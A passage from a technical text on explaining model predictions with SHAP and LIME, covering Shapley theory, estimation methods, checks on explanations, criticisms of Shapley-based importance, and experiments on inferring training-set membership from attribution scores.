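| Shapley values for fever and cough | 30 and 30 | 30 and 35 |

Cough matters more in Model 2, but its Saabas score falls from 40 to 25. The Saabas method uses only the order in which the tree tests the features, and it gives credit for the joint effect to the feature tested later. Averaging over both orders removes the problem.

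The uniqueness theorem states that, once the treatment of missing components is fixed, exactly one additive explanation has all three properties, and its scores are the Shapley values. The core of the proof is a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, also listed symmetry, which requires equal scores for two components that contribute equally to every group. The 2017 paper leaves out symmetry because the other conditions make it redundant.

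The theorem doesn't show that these properties are the right ones to require. Scoring each patch by how much the output drops without it gives the wheels 0.60 and the frame 0.50. These scores violate local accuracy because removing either patch removes their joint effect of 0.40, so it is counted twice. But they are more useful than the SHAP values of 0.40 and 0.30 for deciding which single patch to cover. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which set of properties one prefers.

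The theorem also assumes that the game $v$ is already defined. A model needs a value for every feature, so defining $v$ requires choosing what to substitute for missing features. Different choices can give different Shapley values for the same prediction, and each set of values has all three properties relative to its own game.

### Turning a model into a game

SHAP represents missing features by averaging over them. Lundberg and Lee define the game as

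$$v(S) = E[f(z) \mid z_S],$$

the average output over inputs $z$ that have the same values as $x$ for the features in $S$. For the flu model, the value of the group that contains only sneezing is the average predicted probability among patients who sneeze as often as this one. With no features known, the value is the average prediction for all patients, which becomes the base value $\phi_0$.

This average is hard to estimate. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues give the example of a person whose recorded height is 5.879 feet. Few other people in a dataset will have exactly that height, and even fewer will also match on weight and age, so there are soon only one or no records left to average. Two simplifications avoid the problem.

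The usual one is to assume that the missing features are independent of the known ones. The software can then take the missing values from any record, whether or not it resembles $x$:

$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} f(x_S, b_{\bar{S}}),$$

where $x_S$ is the part of the input that stays, $B$ is a set of reference records and $b_{\bar{S}}$ contains one record's values for the missing features. The records in $B$ are the background data.

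If the model is also linear, averaging its outputs gives the same result as averaging the inputs first. The software can therefore use a single background record, filling in each missing feature with its mean, which takes one model evaluation per mask instead of $|B|$.

Both assumptions can change the scores. Suppose that half of all patients have both fever and chills and the other half have neither, and that the patient in question has both. The table gives the scores for two invented models, one that outputs 1 for any patient with a fever and one that multiplies the two features, so that it outputs 1 only for patients with both:

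| Model | Replacement for a missing feature | Base value | Fever | Chills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | Average over patients who match on the known feature | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fever | Value from any patient | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fever × chills | Value from any patient | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fever × chills | Mean value, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Every row adds up to 1. In the top row, chills get half of the credit although the model doesn't use them, because knowing that a patient has chills reveals that the patient has a fever. Assuming independence removes that credit. In the bottom row, the mean patient has half a fever and half the chills. No such patient exists, and the model's output for this patient, 0.25, is not its average output.

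The same thing happens with real data. Chen and colleagues describe a model that predicts deaths without using body mass index. SHAP values computed by averaging over matching records still gave the index high importance, because it correlates with features the model does use, such as arm circumference and blood pressure. Such scores could help someone check whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through other variables, but they would mislead someone trying to find out what the model computes. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent. Most software uses the independent version, and researchers disagree about whether the unrealistic inputs it creates make the scores unreliable.

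### What the background data do

The background data determine what SHAP compares the input with. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) explains a neural network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. With a sample of the general population as background, age and sex got large scores, since many of the people in it were younger or female. With older men as background, the prediction was the same, but sex no longer mattered and age mattered less. Physical activity mattered much more, because the man was more active than others of his age.

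A single background record can produce strange results, because a feature with the same value in the record and the input always gets a score of zero. In an image experiment, Chen, Lundberg and Lee compared an all-black background with 1,000 random training images. With the black background, dark pixels received very little credit, even where they seemed important to the picture.

An all-zeros record is not neutral either, because the scores depend on how the features are coded. In a linear model described in the 2022 survey, a man's sex gets a score of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, although the two versions of the model make identical predictions.

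A larger background set avoids these accidents but requires more computation. With 1,000 masks and 100 background records, the software must evaluate the model 100,000 times to explain one prediction. Users therefore often take a moderately sized sample of the training or test data, or a few representative records from a clustering algorithm.

### Kernel SHAP

The Shapley formula requires the value of every possible group of components, so $M$ components require $2^M$ masks. That is 8 masks for the bicycle picture, about a million for 20 components, and about $2 \times 10^{25}$ for the bird photograph with 84 superpixels.

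Kernel SHAP avoids this by fitting a weighted regression to masked samples, as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee asked which weights would make the regression return Shapley values. They proved that, with no penalty for complexity, the answer is

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)},$$

where $s$ is the number of components present and $\binom{M}{s}$ is the number of masks that keep exactly $s$ of them.

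If $s$ is 0 or $M$, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the formula has to match the model exactly on the empty input and on the complete one. The software therefore sets $\phi_0$ to the output for the empty input and constrains the scores to add up to the difference between the two outputs. For the bicycle picture, $\phi_0 = 0.10$ and $\phi_A + \phi_B + \phi_C = 0.70$.

Six partial masks remain. Those with one patch have a weight of $2/(3 \cdot 1 \cdot 2) = 1/3$ and those with two patches have a weight of $2/(3 \cdot 2 \cdot 1) = 1/3$, so all six count equally. The solution is easiest to find by pairing each patch with its complement:

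- With only A present, the model outputs 0.30 and the formula gives $0.10 + \phi_A$. The error is $0.20 - \phi_A$.
- With only B and C present, the model outputs 0.20. The formula gives $0.10 + \phi_B + \phi_C$, which the constraint turns into $0.80 - \phi_A$. The error is $\phi_A - 0.60$.

These two masks add $(\phi_A - 0.20)^2 + (\phi_A - 0.60)^2$ to the loss. This sum is smallest at $\phi_A = 0.40$, the midpoint of 0.20 and 0.60. The pair for B gives $\phi_B = 0.30$, the midpoint of 0.10 and 0.50, and both errors for C are smallest at $\phi_C = 0$. The three scores add up to 0.70, so they satisfy the constraint and solve the regression.

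With more components, the weights become very uneven. For ten components, a mask that keeps one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. The samples at the extremes are the most informative about individual components, because they show the effect of adding one component to an empty input or removing one from a complete input.

Unlike LIME, Kernel SHAP gives samples that keep almost none of the input's features as much weight as samples that keep almost all of them. Its scores therefore describe the model's behavior over the whole range from the background to the input, and are not local in LIME's sense.

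For large $M$, Kernel SHAP samples masks with probabilities proportional to these weights. For the bird photograph, about 20% of the masks would keep a single superpixel or all but one, and only about 14% would keep between 28 and 56, the range that contains nearly all of LIME's coin-toss masks. According to *PolySHAP* (2026), choosing uniformly at random how many components to keep, and then choosing which ones, gives better estimates and has theoretical guarantees.

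The estimates converge to the true Shapley values as the number of masks grows, but how many are needed depends on the model. *Shapley Values* (2025) points out that if the model's output is a plain sum of component effects, the estimates are exact once the sample contains enough different masks to determine every score. For other models, *Adalina* (2026) derives an upper limit on the number of masks that an unbiased version of Kernel SHAP needs. This limit grows in proportion to $M \log M / \epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable straight-line distance between the estimated and true scores, so halving $\epsilon$ quadruples the limit. For a model that outputs a probability and an image with 84 superpixels, the limit is about 1.1 million masks for an error of at most 0.1 in 95% of runs. This is a worst case, and still far fewer than the $2^{84}$ possible masks.

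Sampling makes the scores random, so running Kernel SHAP twice on the same input can give different scores. Checking that the scores add up to the prediction won't detect this, because Kernel SHAP forces them to add up even if the sample is far too small. Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports sampled Shapley values also report whether the estimates converged.

### Linear, Deep and Tree SHAP

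If the type of model is known, its structure can replace most or all of the sampling. **Linear SHAP** is the simplest case. For a linear model with independent features, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i]),$$

its weight times its distance from the average. If a model of monthly heating bills adds $0.50 for each square metre, a home of 120 square metres in a city where the average is 80 gets a score of $20 for its size. The base value is the model's output for the average home. There is nothing to sample, and the computation takes one multiplication per feature.

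**Deep SHAP** extends this idea to neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that runs the network on both the input and a reference input and then traces the difference in output back through the layers. Deep SHAP works in three steps:

1. It computes Shapley values for each small part of the network, such as a weighted sum or an activation function, for which a simple solution exists.
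2. It divides each value by the difference between that part's input and its reference input. The result is a multiplier, the change in output per unit of change in input.
3. It combines the multipliers from output to input, multiplying along each path and adding up the paths, in the same way that backpropagation combines derivatives.

The result is an approximation because step 3 treats the network as linear between the reference and the input. For example, suppose a neuron computes $2x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1), the sum and the output are both 2. For the reference (0, 0), the sum is −1 and the output is 0. The activation function therefore has a multiplier of 2/3, and Deep SHAP gives the two features $2 \times 2/3 \approx 1.33$ and $1 \times 2/3 \approx 0.67$. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to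 2, so here too the total does not reveal the error in the individual scores.

The 2017 version of Deep SHAP used one reference, the average input. Chen, Lundberg and Lee showed that this is wrong for non-linear models, even if the features are independent, and that the method should compute scores against many background records and average them. The amount of computation then grows with the size of the network and the number of background records, but not with $2^M$. In one test, they used an extension of Deep SHAP to explain a digit classifier that fed a neural network's output into an ensemble of decision trees. The extension was about ten times faster than sampling methods with 100,000 samples per explanation. They warn that Deep SHAP doesn't guarantee all the properties of exact Shapley values, and recommend exact methods or simpler models for high-stakes decisions.

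**Tree SHAP**, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, works on decision trees and on ensembles that sum the outputs of many trees. It needs the structure of each tree and the number of training records that reached each node. If a split tests a feature that is present, the algorithm follows the branch the input takes. If the feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights their results by the share of training records that went down each. This estimates $E[f(z) \mid z_S]$ without separate background data.

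Doing this separately for every group of features would still take $2^M$ passes through the tree. Tree SHAP makes one pass and keeps track of the proportion of all groups that would reach each leaf. It counts groups of different sizes separately, because the Shapley formula weights them differently. This reduces the number of steps from the order of $TL2^M$ to the order of $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in a tree and $D$ the maximum depth. For 1,000 trees of depth 10, $TLD^2$ is about 100 million. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from such a model with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

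Tree SHAP computes exact Shapley values for this game, but the game only approximates the average over matching records, so Chen and colleagues classify the method as biased. A later variant, Interventional Tree SHAP, takes missing values from background data instead. It uses no random sampling, and its results are exact if independence is assumed. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of background records.

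| Method | Models | What it needs | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley formula | Any | Queries and background data | $2^M$ masks, each filled from every background record |
| Kernel SHAP | Any | Queries and background data | A chosen number of masks, each filled from every background record |
| Linear SHAP | Linear | Weights and feature means | One multiplication per feature |
| Deep SHAP | Neural networks | The network's internals and background data | Grows with network size and number of background records |
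| Tree SHAP | Trees and sums of trees | Tree structure and record counts | About $TLD^2$ steps |

### The experiments of 2017

Lundberg and Lee first tested how many model evaluations Kernel SHAP needs, comparing it with LIME and with Shapley sampling, an older method that estimates each feature's value separately from random orderings of the features. They explained one input for each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. For every number of evaluations, they repeated the estimate 200 times and plotted the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Kernel SHAP came closer to the true Shapley values with fewer evaluations than Shapley sampling did, particularly when they added a Lasso penalty to the regression.

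LIME's scores differed noticeably from the Shapley values on both trees. In a similar test that Lundberg and Lee published in 2016, some of LIME's scores for the 10-feature tree had the opposite sign to the Shapley values. These differences show how much the kernel matters, but not that LIME's scores were wrong, since LIME doesn't try to estimate Shapley values.

Two inputs are little evidence for a claim about efficiency. The 2022 survey compared four sampling methods on three real datasets, using Interventional Tree SHAP to compute the correct values. On the datasets with 10 and 79 features, a version of Kernel SHAP that also queries the complement of every mask it draws converged fastest. On the dataset with 280 features, methods that estimate each feature's SHAP value separately did better. Chen and colleagues suspected that these methods benefit from using fewer samples on features that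 hardly matter. When they added 100 irrelevant features to the smallest dataset, convergence slowed, but it slowed least for the methods that adapt their sampling in this way.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP agrees with how people assign credit. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave them one of two problems:

- 30 people saw a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had either fever or cough, 2 if the patient had both and 0 if neither. They divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. The Shapley values are 1 and 1.
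- 52 people read about three men who earned a dollar for each question that the best of them answered correctly. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earned $5. The participants divided the money. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0.

In both cases, the most common answer was much closer to SHAP's than to LIME's or, for the money problem, DeepLIFT's. But the sickness problem is a weak test of Shapley's rule. The two symptoms play identical roles, so any method that treats them alike and whose attributions add up to 2 gives the same answer. A later study has the same weakness. Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide a rise in risk from 20 to 80 between fever and cough, and most split it equally, as SHAP does.

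The money problem is more informative because the men's contributions differ. However, it is about dividing earnings fairly, which is what Shapley designed the rule for. People may agree with the rule in that problem and still misread SHAP values for a classifier with hundreds of features.

Lundberg and Lee's final experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits. It compared Kernel SHAP, LIME, the original DeepLIFT and a newer version of DeepLIFT that approximates Shapley values more closely. They used each method's scores to choose 20% of the pixels to erase from images of an 8, to try to make the network classify them as a 3. They measured the change in the log odds between the two digits over 20 images, and concluded that better estimates of SHAP values identify more effective pixels to erase. The comparison was not quite even, because the two versions of DeepLIFT explained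 a layer just before the output, while Kernel SHAP and LIME explained the output itself and used 50,000 samples per explanation.

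## Checking an explanation before relying on it

LIME and SHAP return scores for any input, even if the sample was too small or the masked inputs looked nothing like the training data, so the user has to test the scores separately. The table lists the main checks and the computation each needs for a photograph that LIME explains with its default of 1,000 masked samples.

| Check | Fault it can reveal | Extra model evaluations |
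|---|---|---|
| Repeat the explanation ten times with new random masks | The sample is too small | 10,000 |
| Change the segmentation or the fill colour | The scores depend on how the user divides the image or removes patches | 1,000 per setting |
| Change the kernel width | The scores hold for only one definition of "near" | None, because LIME can reweight the outputs it already has |
| Change SHAP's background data | The background set is too small or unsuitable | Number of masks × number of background records |
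| Predict the outputs for new masks | A linear formula fits the model badly | A few hundred |
| Remove the top-ranked components | The prediction does not depend on them | One per step |

### Repeating the explanation

Because LIME draws its masks at random, two runs on the same input can rank the components differently. Lindl and colleagues ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs, keeping the patches (superpixels) fixed, and compared the rankings of the ten strongest patches. The average agreement was 0.889 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). If the top patches change from run to run, the user needs more samples or fewer patches.

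Plotting the model's outputs for the masked samples can show whether they vary enough to distinguish the patches of an image. Rashid and colleagues divided a photograph of a hyena into 50, 100, 150 and 200 patches. With more patches, the outputs for the 1,000 masked samples fell into a narrower range, and the patches' scores became small and nearly equal. Drawing more masks in the same way does little to widen that range.

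A ranking of features can be stable across runs and still be wrong. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, generated data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide them into six regions, with three features determining the label in each region. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. In several regions, LIME mostly chose the features that separated the regions and missed the ones that determined the label within the region. For tabular data, LIME by default draws new values with the same spread as the training data, so many of its samples came from other regions. When Zhang and colleagues cut the spread to a tenth for one of the points, LIME found the three features that determined the label in that point's region.

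In one experiment, LIME was run repeatedly on a classifier that separated messages about electronics from messages about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one message, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. For another, it selected uninformative words. Running LIME again can't show whether it failed on the second message or the classifier relied on those words.

### Changing the segmentation

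Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, trained a network to recognise malaria in images of blood cells. They took 85 infected cells that it had classified correctly and compared LIME's top patch with the area that a person had marked as relevant. The overlap is the area the two have in common divided by the area they cover together:

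| Segmentation algorithm | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

The network was the same throughout, so the differences come from the choice of algorithm and its settings. The ranking of the algorithms is less informative, because Schallner and colleagues tuned them to maximise this overlap. Overlap also measures agreement with people rather than with the network, so a correct explanation would have scored close to zero if the network had relied on a stain in the corner of the image.

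### Masked samples outside the training data

Almost none of the photographs used to train an image classifier have half their area covered by flat grey patches, so training does little to control the classifier's output on such pictures. LIME and Kernel SHAP nevertheless compute their scores from that output.

In an example from *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019), a model gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for "freight car". The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square hid part of the car, but to 0.003 when grey patches covered much of the background and left the car visible. A regression on such samples credits the background with importance that belongs to the car. Across 100,000 masked samples from 200 photographs, the model's top label was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood"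 (a mushroom) about 20% of the time, so a low probability for the original class may mean only that the masked sample resembles a jigsaw puzzle.

Masking can also remove too little information. Agarwal and Nguyen filled the bird's outline with blur or grey in 1,000 photographs and tested whether a classifier could still identify the species. It was correct on 92.3% of the original photographs, 26.4% of those with a blurred bird and 13.3% of those with a grey one.

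Masking can also produce impossible inputs from tabular data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes a dataset in which the third feature is the product of the first two. If the features are a room's length, width and area, Kernel SHAP may combine a length of 4 metres and a width of 5 metres with an area of 60 square metres from another record. No such room exists, but the model's output for it still affects the scores. Because masked samples can be distinguished from real data, someone can also build a model that treats them differently, which makes its explanations misleading.

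One remedy is inpainting, in which a second network paints plausible content over the removed patches. Agarwal and Nguyen used an inpainter called DeepFill. In 2026 Lindl and colleagues compared it with a newer one, LaMa, and with LIME's usual mean-colour fill:

| | Mean colour | DeepFill | LaMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real photographs (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Agreement between ten runs (higher is better) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
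| Crop test, average score (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.64 to −1.74 | −1.69 to −1.82 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | about 9 | about 12 |

The first row compares an image network's responses to masked samples and to real photographs. By this measure, DeepFill's samples were less realistic than those filled with plain colour. The crop test crops the image to the smallest rectangle around the high-scoring patches and runs the classifier again. A small crop with a high probability gives a low score. LaMa's best result corresponds to a probability about 21% higher than plain LIME's for a crop of the same size. This modest gain took almost three times the computing time, and the scores varied much more between images than between methods.

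Agarwal and Nguyen found that inpainting made LIME's results more consistent between runs, whereas Lindl and colleagues found that it made them less consistent. Agarwal and Nguyen used 500 samples per run, filled patches with grey and compared whole heatmaps, whereas Lindl and colleagues used 1,000 samples, filled patches with their mean colour and compared the top ten patches. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Lindl and colleagues suspect that inpainting adds variation because what the inpainting network paints over one patch depends on which other patches are missing.

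Realistic content can still be wrong. In one photograph, LaMa painted three rose hips back in because a few of their pixels remained around the edges of the mask. They disappeared only when Lindl and colleagues widened the mask by 8 pixels.

### Changing SHAP's background data

The first check is to draw a new background sample from the same population and recompute the SHAP scores. If they change noticeably, the sample is too small. The second is to draw the sample from a different population. The scores may then change without anything being wrong, because they are measured relative to the background population, so anyone reading them has to know which population the user chose.

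Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest choosing the reference to suit the purpose. If the model has rejected someone's loan application, the reference could be a record with the same age but a better education. Age then gets a score of zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change.

They also tested the version of SHAP that averages over matching records. In a linear model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients, it gave non-zero scores to seven of the ten features even though the model ignored them, as with body mass index in the earlier example. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data makes this much worse, because no two patients then share an exact value. Once the value of any one feature is fixed, only the patient's own record matches, so the first feature in the order gets all the credit. Each feature comes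 first equally often, so all ten get the same score.

The user should also explain the same model output throughout. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines whether explanations of a model's log odds, probability and final decision agree. They can differ even in a simple logistic model. Suppose the log odds are −4 when neither of two features is present, the first feature adds 4 and the second adds 2. When both are present, the first feature's SHAP value is twice the second's for the log odds, but about 2.6 times as large for the probability.

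### Testing the fit on new masks

LIME calculates its $R^2$ on the same samples it used to fit the regression, so the value can be high by chance. If the model's outputs were pure noise, an ordinary regression on 84 patches would still have an expected $R^2$ of about 0.08 with 1,000 samples and 0.85 with 100. To avoid this, one can draw a few hundred new masks, use the fitted formula to predict the model's outputs on them, and calculate $R^2$ from those predictions. For pure noise, this $R^2$ would be zero or negative.

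The new masks should match the intended use. A test of what happens when one or two patches disappear should use masks that remove one or two, because a formula can predict the outputs for half-masked images well and still predict these outputs poorly. A good result also doesn't show that the masked samples are realistic, since the formula may just be accurately describing how the model responds to grey patches.

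This check works less well for SHAP. In the bicycle example, the exact SHAP values predict 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 for a picture that shows only the wheels, while the model outputs 0.30. The scores are still correct, so a poor fit may only be a sign of strong interactions.

### Removing the top-ranked components

If the scores are right, removing the highest-scoring components should lower the prediction quickly. The deletion test removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest, records the probability after each step and calculates the area under the resulting curve, with a smaller area being better.

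Agarwal and Nguyen ran this test on two sets of 2,000 images:

| Method | ImageNet (mostly objects) | Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.208 | 0.215 |
| Sliding a grey square over the image | 0.200 | 0.256 |
| LIME with grey patches | 0.136 | 0.192 |
| LIME with inpainting | 0.117 | 0.158 |

The comparison with random scores is essential because removing pixels in any order eventually destroys the prediction. The sliding square did worse than random scores on scenes. The test blanked out pixels instead of inpainting them, so a shared removal method can't explain the better result of LIME with inpainting. But images with blanked-out pixels are unlike the training data, which may cause part of any fall in probability.

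The test has to remove patches cumulatively. If a model recognises a dog from either its head or its tail, hiding only the head may not change the prediction, even though the head's high score is correct. The test also checks only the order of the scores. LIME gave the bicycle's wheels 0.467 and SHAP gave them 0.40, but both ranked the patches in the same order, so the test gives identical results for both.

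### Objections to Shapley-based importance

Passing these checks doesn't settle whether Shapley values are the right measure of importance. The usual argument for them is that they are the only scores with a certain set of properties. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) uses a slightly different list of properties, which includes additivity, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each.

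Sundararajan and Najmi answer that uniqueness means little while the choice of game remains open. They also found an error in the 2017 theorem, which left out symmetry as redundant when it is needed as a fourth condition. For example, a method that always adds the wheels first, then the frame, then the sky gives these patches scores of 0.20, 0.50 and 0. This method satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but its scores are not the Shapley values, which are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.

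Deep SHAP can also give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, because it works through each network layer by layer. For example, a model might multiply three features, all equal to 1, with a reference of 0. If the network multiplies the first two and then the third, Deep SHAP gives the three features 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it starts with the last two, they get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The exact Shapley values are 1/3 each in both cases.

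Kumar and colleagues argue that neither common way of handling missing features is satisfactory. Averaging over matching records requires a model of how all the features relate, while assuming the features are independent produces impossible inputs.

Kumar and colleagues summarise the arguments for each side of this dilemma. Merrick and Taly prefer the independent version because it never credits an unused feature, and they read its scores as explaining why the model gave this output rather than the output for a chosen reference. Adler and colleagues value crediting unused features because it can expose discrimination through a proxy, such as a person's neighbourhood. Aas and colleagues and Frye and colleagues have developed ways to generate realistic values for the missing features, but these require more modelling.

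Duplicated information is harder to deal with. Suppose a second feature always carries the same information as the bicycle's frame, and SHAP averages over matching records. The model's predictions stay the same, but the scores change:

| | Wheels | Frame | Copy of the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copy | 0.40 | 0.30 | – |
| With the copy | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The frame and its copy together get 0.23 instead of 0.30. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different figures if only one of them lists a sensitive feature and its proxy separately. Frye and colleagues propose averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. This gives the copy zero and restores the original scores. Kumar and colleagues object that the result depends on how much the user knows about the causes.

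They also warn against reading a score as advice on how to change a feature. Suppose the model is $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average output is 0. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, so the SHAP value is +2. At $x = 2$ the output falls to 1, so the positive SHAP value doesn't mean that increasing $x$ would raise the output further.

Other criticism starts from logical rules. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature irrelevant to the prediction can get a non-zero Shapley value, and that a relevant one can get zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines a feature as relevant if it appears in at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. It proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, irrelevant features can get higher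 scores than relevant ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the problem comes from counting groups of features that an explanation should ignore, and calls the whole approach fundamentally flawed.

In an invented example, a lender's model rejects only applicants who have a debt and no guarantor. All four combinations of debt and guarantor are equally common, so the model approves 75% of applicants. It approves one applicant who has both a debt and a guarantor. Having a guarantor is enough for approval, so her debt is irrelevant under the rule-based definition. But the debt still has a Shapley value of −0.125, while the guarantor has +0.375.

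The score for the debt is correct, since knowing only that an applicant has a debt lowers the chance of approval from 75% to 50%. SHAP measures how much each fact moves the average prediction, while the rule-based definition identifies which facts were enough for this decision. The criticism is valid when someone uses SHAP to find which facts were enough, but it doesn't show that SHAP fails to measure how facts move the average prediction.

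### Choosing between LIME and SHAP

LIME suits a user who wants a short list of words or patches and an account of how the model behaves near one input. It evaluates the model once per masked sample, so checking an explanation is practical. At 1,000 samples per explanation, a first explanation of a photograph, ten repeats, four changes of segmentation or fill, and 200 new masks take 15,200 evaluations.

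SHAP is the better choice if the scores must account for the whole prediction, or if the question involves a specific reference group. It also has no kernel width to choose. For decision trees, Tree SHAP removes the sampling noise, so the run doesn't need to be repeated.

For other models, the amount of computation depends on the number of background examples. With a single fill image, Kernel SHAP needs one evaluation per mask, like LIME. In the earlier example with 100 background records, ten repeats would add a million evaluations to the first 100,000. Counting requests can understate the computation. If a prediction service accepts 100 inputs per request, the first explanation needs 1,000 requests, but the model still processes 100,000 inputs.

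Sometimes another method works better than either LIME or SHAP. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes an experiment in which people edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident in its classification, without changing the reviews' meaning to a human reader. LIME's explanations did not help them, but they did much better with the word weights of a single linear model that imitated the language model across all reviews.

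## Inferring membership from the explanation itself

The most direct way to infer membership from an explanation uses only its scores. The attacker submits a person's record to a service that returns attributions, then decides from the size of the scores whether the record was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues introduced this attack in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, mainly for gradient explanations, with a smaller test on LIME.

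### The variance test

For a record $x$ whose attribution has $n$ scores $\phi_i(x)$ with mean $\bar\phi(x)$, the attack computes

$$\text{Var}(\phi(x)) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\phi_i(x) - \bar\phi(x)\big)^2$$

and guesses "member" if the result is at most a threshold $\tau$.

Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so a small change to one feature of a member should barely affect the output. Every entry of the gradient should therefore be close to zero. Near the boundary the output changes quickly, so the entries are larger and differ more from one another.

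A logistic model shows how large the effect can be. If the model has weights $w$ and gives a record probability $p$, its gradient at that record is $p(1-p)w$. With invented weights of 3, 1 and −1:

| Predicted probability | Gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.72, 0.24, −0.24 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.030, 0.010, −0.010 | 0.0008 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the attacker would classify the second record as a member and the first as a non-member. But the model gives an easy record a probability near 1 whether or not it trained on that record, and it does the same for a record it confidently gets wrong. The test therefore works only if confident predictions are noticeably more common among members.

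To find $\tau$, the attacker trains one or three shadow models with the target's architecture and training settings, and takes the threshold that best separates their members from their non-members. Shokri and colleagues also computed the best threshold for the target itself, to show the worst case. A real attacker could not do this, because it requires knowing who the target's members are. With three shadow models, the attack came close to this worst case.

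### Where gradients leaked

The experiments used six datasets. Purchase contains shopping histories, which the model sorts into 100 groups of customers. Texas is the hospital data described earlier. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs. Hospital contains records of diabetic patients, and the model predicts whether they will be readmitted within 30 days. Adult contains census records, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

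For each dataset, Shokri and colleagues drew four samples, trained a model on half of each sample and kept the other half as non-members. They attacked all four models, using the other three as shadow models where there was enough data. They repeated this 25 times, giving 100 attacks per dataset, each on equal numbers of members and non-members.

The "crude attack" column below applies the earlier baseline formula to the two accuracies beside it:

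| Dataset | Features | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Crude attack | Gradient variance attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 600 | 100% | 75% | 62.5% | Succeeded |
| Texas | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | 73% | Succeeded |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | 84% | Failed |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | 70% | Failed |
| Hospital | 127 | 64% | 61% | 51.5% | Failed |
| Adult | 14 before recoding | 85% | 85% | 50% | Failed |

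The failures have different causes. The Hospital and Adult models hardly overfitted, and attacks that used the model's loss failed on them too. The image models overfitted badly, so they held plenty of membership information, but the variance of the gradient differs so much between images that a single threshold can't separate members from non-members.

Shokri and colleagues then generated artificial data with between 1 and 10,000 features. With up to about 100 features, the size of the gradient was almost uncorrelated with membership. A correlation appeared at around 1,000 features and weakened at the highest feature counts, where the network could no longer fit its training data. The range in which the correlation appeared depended on the size of the network, so these figures don't apply to every network.

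Variance discards most of the information in the attribution, so they also trained a neural network to recognise members from the whole list of scores. It did slightly better than the variance test on Purchase and Texas but performed very poorly on CIFAR-10, Hospital and Adult. Other methods that work backwards through the network, such as integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input), leaked somewhat less membership information than the plain gradient.

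### The test of LIME

Each LIME explanation took a few seconds to compute, so the full-scale experiment would have taken weeks or months. Shokri and colleagues instead trained each model on only 1,000 records and tested the attack on those records and 1,000 non-members. They used only the Purchase and Texas datasets, with 20 repetitions instead of 100. For comparison, they repeated the gradient attack at this scale and also attacked SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added.

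| Explanation | Purchase | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |
| SmoothGrad | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |
| Gradient | No better than guessing | Better than guessing |

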